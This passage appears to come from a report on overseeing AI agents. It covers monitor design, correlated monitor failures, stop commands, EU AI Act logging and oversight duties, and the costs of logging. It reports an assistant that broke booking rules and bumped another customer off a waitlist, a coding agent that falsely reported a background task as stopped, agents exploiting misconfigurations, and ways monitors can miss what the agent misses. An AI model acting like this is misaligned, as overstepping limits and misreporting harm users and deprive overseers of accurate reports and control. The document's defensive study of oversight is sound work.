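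### Permitted tools, unapproved ends

In August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported that an AI assistant had booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed. According to GovTechReview's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026), the assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list. The user got the booking but had not approved the method, and the assistant could not reverse it.

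Permissions usually specify which tools an agent may use, with much less detail about what it may use them for. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, describe an assistant that has to prepare a report from approved records. It can process them locally or send them to an outside service. Either way it produces the report, but using the outside service discloses the records to another company, and permission to read a document doesn't necessarily include permission to share it.

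*Kairos* (2026) points out that whether an effect is authorised often depends on intentions that nobody can specify in advance. A gate that must release or refuse an action immediately will therefore either refuse legitimate work or let attacks through. *Kairos* instead holds effects in a staging area and judges them before they become final, much as the company holds its refunds for 30 minutes. If it refuses an effect, it has to tell the agent, which might otherwise carry on as if the effect had happened.

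The most direct check is to compare the result with an end state that the user approved beforehand, as some software tools already do. This check depends on how completely the end state is described. A user who asks for a place in Tuesday's class is unlikely to add that nobody else should lose theirs. Arora argues more generally that a monitor can only be as good as the boundary it checks against.

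### When the monitor fails with the agent

A monitor adds little if its errors are correlated with those of another monitor or of the agent it oversees. If the monitor and the agent run on the same language model, both may misclassify a table called "orders_old" as a backup when it holds live orders. Both may also read the same misleading web page, or the monitor may run on a machine that the agent can take over.

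An average sensitivity can hide this. Suppose the company's monitor catches 90% of planted deletions, but only 40% of those the agent mistakes for clean-ups. The second figure matters more, because these are the deletions an honest but mistaken agent will attempt. The company should therefore collect the cases the agent gets wrong and test the monitor on those separately.

### Someone owns the alert

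Splunk, a Cisco company that sells monitoring software, surveyed 2,050 people in IT operations and engineering. In the results, which Infosecurity Magazine reported in October 2026, 38% said their organisation had not clearly defined who is responsible for monitoring AI, and 42% said their main difficulty in observing AI was that a different team was responsible for it.

These figures come from a vendor that gains if companies worry about monitoring. The 42% is also ambiguous, because it may include respondents whose colleagues monitor the agents. They may find that inconvenient, but someone is still responsible for the alerts. The 38% is more worrying, because if nobody is responsible for answering an alert, the reaction time has no upper limit.

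The owner must also be able to judge the alert. Srikumar and Nguyen note that a reviewer at the bank has to decide whether an agent's judgement about a customer was defensible or discriminatory. A security analyst who is excellent at spotting stolen passwords may have no idea how to decide that. Planting an alert that somebody must resolve at an awkward hour, such as Sunday night, would test whether the owner responds and understands the case.

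### A stop reaches every running copy

Li and colleagues also tested whether the three coding agents could stop tasks they had started in the background. Codex CLI stopped them precisely. Gemini CLI had no tool for it. Claude Code reported success and removed the task from its list, but the process kept running, so an engineer who relied on the report would wrongly believe the task had stopped. Each agent's result was the same in all five runs.

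Zhou and Zhang note that a helper agent may also keep working after the agent that started it has changed its plan, and that a queued message may go out after someone has withdrawn approval. Participants at a workshop held by NIST, the US standards institute, warned that isolating one machine may not contain an agent with access to several connected services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Revoking credentials cuts off more of that access than isolating a machine does, but only the organisation that issued a credential can revoke it.

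Even a fairly reliable stop command can fail when there are many copies. If it has an independent 99% chance of stopping each of fifty copies, the chance that all fifty stop is $0.99^{50}$, or about 61%. The company can test the command by starting a known number of harmless copies, helpers and queued jobs, issuing the command, and counting what is still active on its machines and at outside services, without relying on the command's own report.

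### What the law and official guidance require

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify situations when the system may present a risk, and must help both its provider and the organisations that use it with monitoring. The article specifies what the logs must contain at a minimum only for certain systems that identify people by biometric data.

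Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, detect anomalies, resist over-relying on it, override its output and stop it in a safe state. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law has moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as machinery. The bank's agents would probably count as high-risk if they assess people's creditworthiness, while the company's coding agent probably would not.

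Both articles assume a good deal of visibility. A provider can log the relevant events only if it can foresee which ones will matter, and an overseer can detect an anomaly only if it appears where they can look, in time to act. Huang objects that Article 14 does not specify the level at which oversight must operate, so a person who approves every operation might satisfy it and still miss where the operations lead. But a law that covers both hiring software and medical devices can hardly set a single level, and its requirement that oversight suit the system's autonomy arguably covers sequences of operations. A harder problem is that records are split between organisations. The Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months, but only the logs under their control, and much of the bank's evidence is outside the bank's control.

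Official guidance is more specific about agents but voluntary. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends starting with low-risk tasks and monitoring continuously. Cybersecurity Dive quotes its advice that people approve actions "where the cost of error is high", such as deleting critical records. In July the Directorate added that organisations should be able to see an agent's activities and decisions throughout a task and to interrupt it.

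*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA in October 2026, comes closest to questioning the seven assumptions. It addresses organisations that train or test very capable agents, and it lists validating and securing the monitors as a separate practice. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, it also tells these organisations to route network traffic through a monitored gateway and to expect that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations.

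Its definition of a control incident covers only actions that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take. This makes sense for counting incidents afterwards, but a reviewer who has just received an alert can't yet know whether a malicious web page caused the agent's action, so the first response has to be the same either way.

### The costs of fuller records

Most of these checks need more records, and Srikumar and Nguyen doubt that the bank could afford to keep and process every model call, reasoning step and tool call. The volume grows quickly. Lebanon24 cites a security vendor that counted about 1.28 million commands from coding agents in four weeks, in response to about 132,000 user requests, or nearly ten commands per request.

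Checking the records in real time also takes computing power. Anthropic's classifiers for detecting policy violations in a model's output once added 23% to its computing costs. Anthropic cut this to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a more intensive check only on what the light check flags. However, problems that the light check misses never reach the second check. If the light check flags 95% of real problems and the second check confirms 90% of those, together they catch 85.5%, and improving the second check could raise that to at most 95%.

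Sampling takes even fewer resources. Network engineers often record only one packet in 1,000, which works well for activity that repeats. At that rate, the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face reconstructed would have left about 18 entries, perhaps enough to notice. But a single $9,000 refund to the wrong account would have a 99.9% chance of going unrecorded.

Fuller records also threaten privacy. A complete log of the bank's agents contains passports, credit histories and a model's speculation about why somebody missed a payment. Extra copies create more opportunities for theft, and each added reviewer sees customers' private details. Li and colleagues found that content the agents had fetched stayed in the session transcript after the task in all 15 runs. Protecting privacy conflicts with keeping a log that nobody can alter, because nobody can delete a customer's passport number from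 it. The bank could keep personal details in a separate store and put only references to them in the permanent log. It could then delete the details, but later investigators would be unable to see what the agent had read.

Checking more records also produces more false alarms. The company's ten reviewers already fall behind at 1,000 alerts a day, and nine more checks of the same kind on other records would bring the total to about 10,000. But some records make alerts quicker to review. If the ticket system's entries appear next to the database's, an engineer can see at once that a manager ordered a deletion. OpenAI's first whole-run monitor was deliberately cautious, and the company says it has been reducing needless interruptions since, but doesn't say by how much.

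Srikumar and Nguyen recommend that organisations monitor most heavily where the stakes are highest. They answer the objection that restricting agents would be better than watching them by arguing that restrictions alone work only for failures somebody has predicted. Their own proposal has a milder form of the same problem, since somebody has to predict which agents can do serious harm. For example, many companies would have put Lemkin's project in the lowest tier because it was a prototype.
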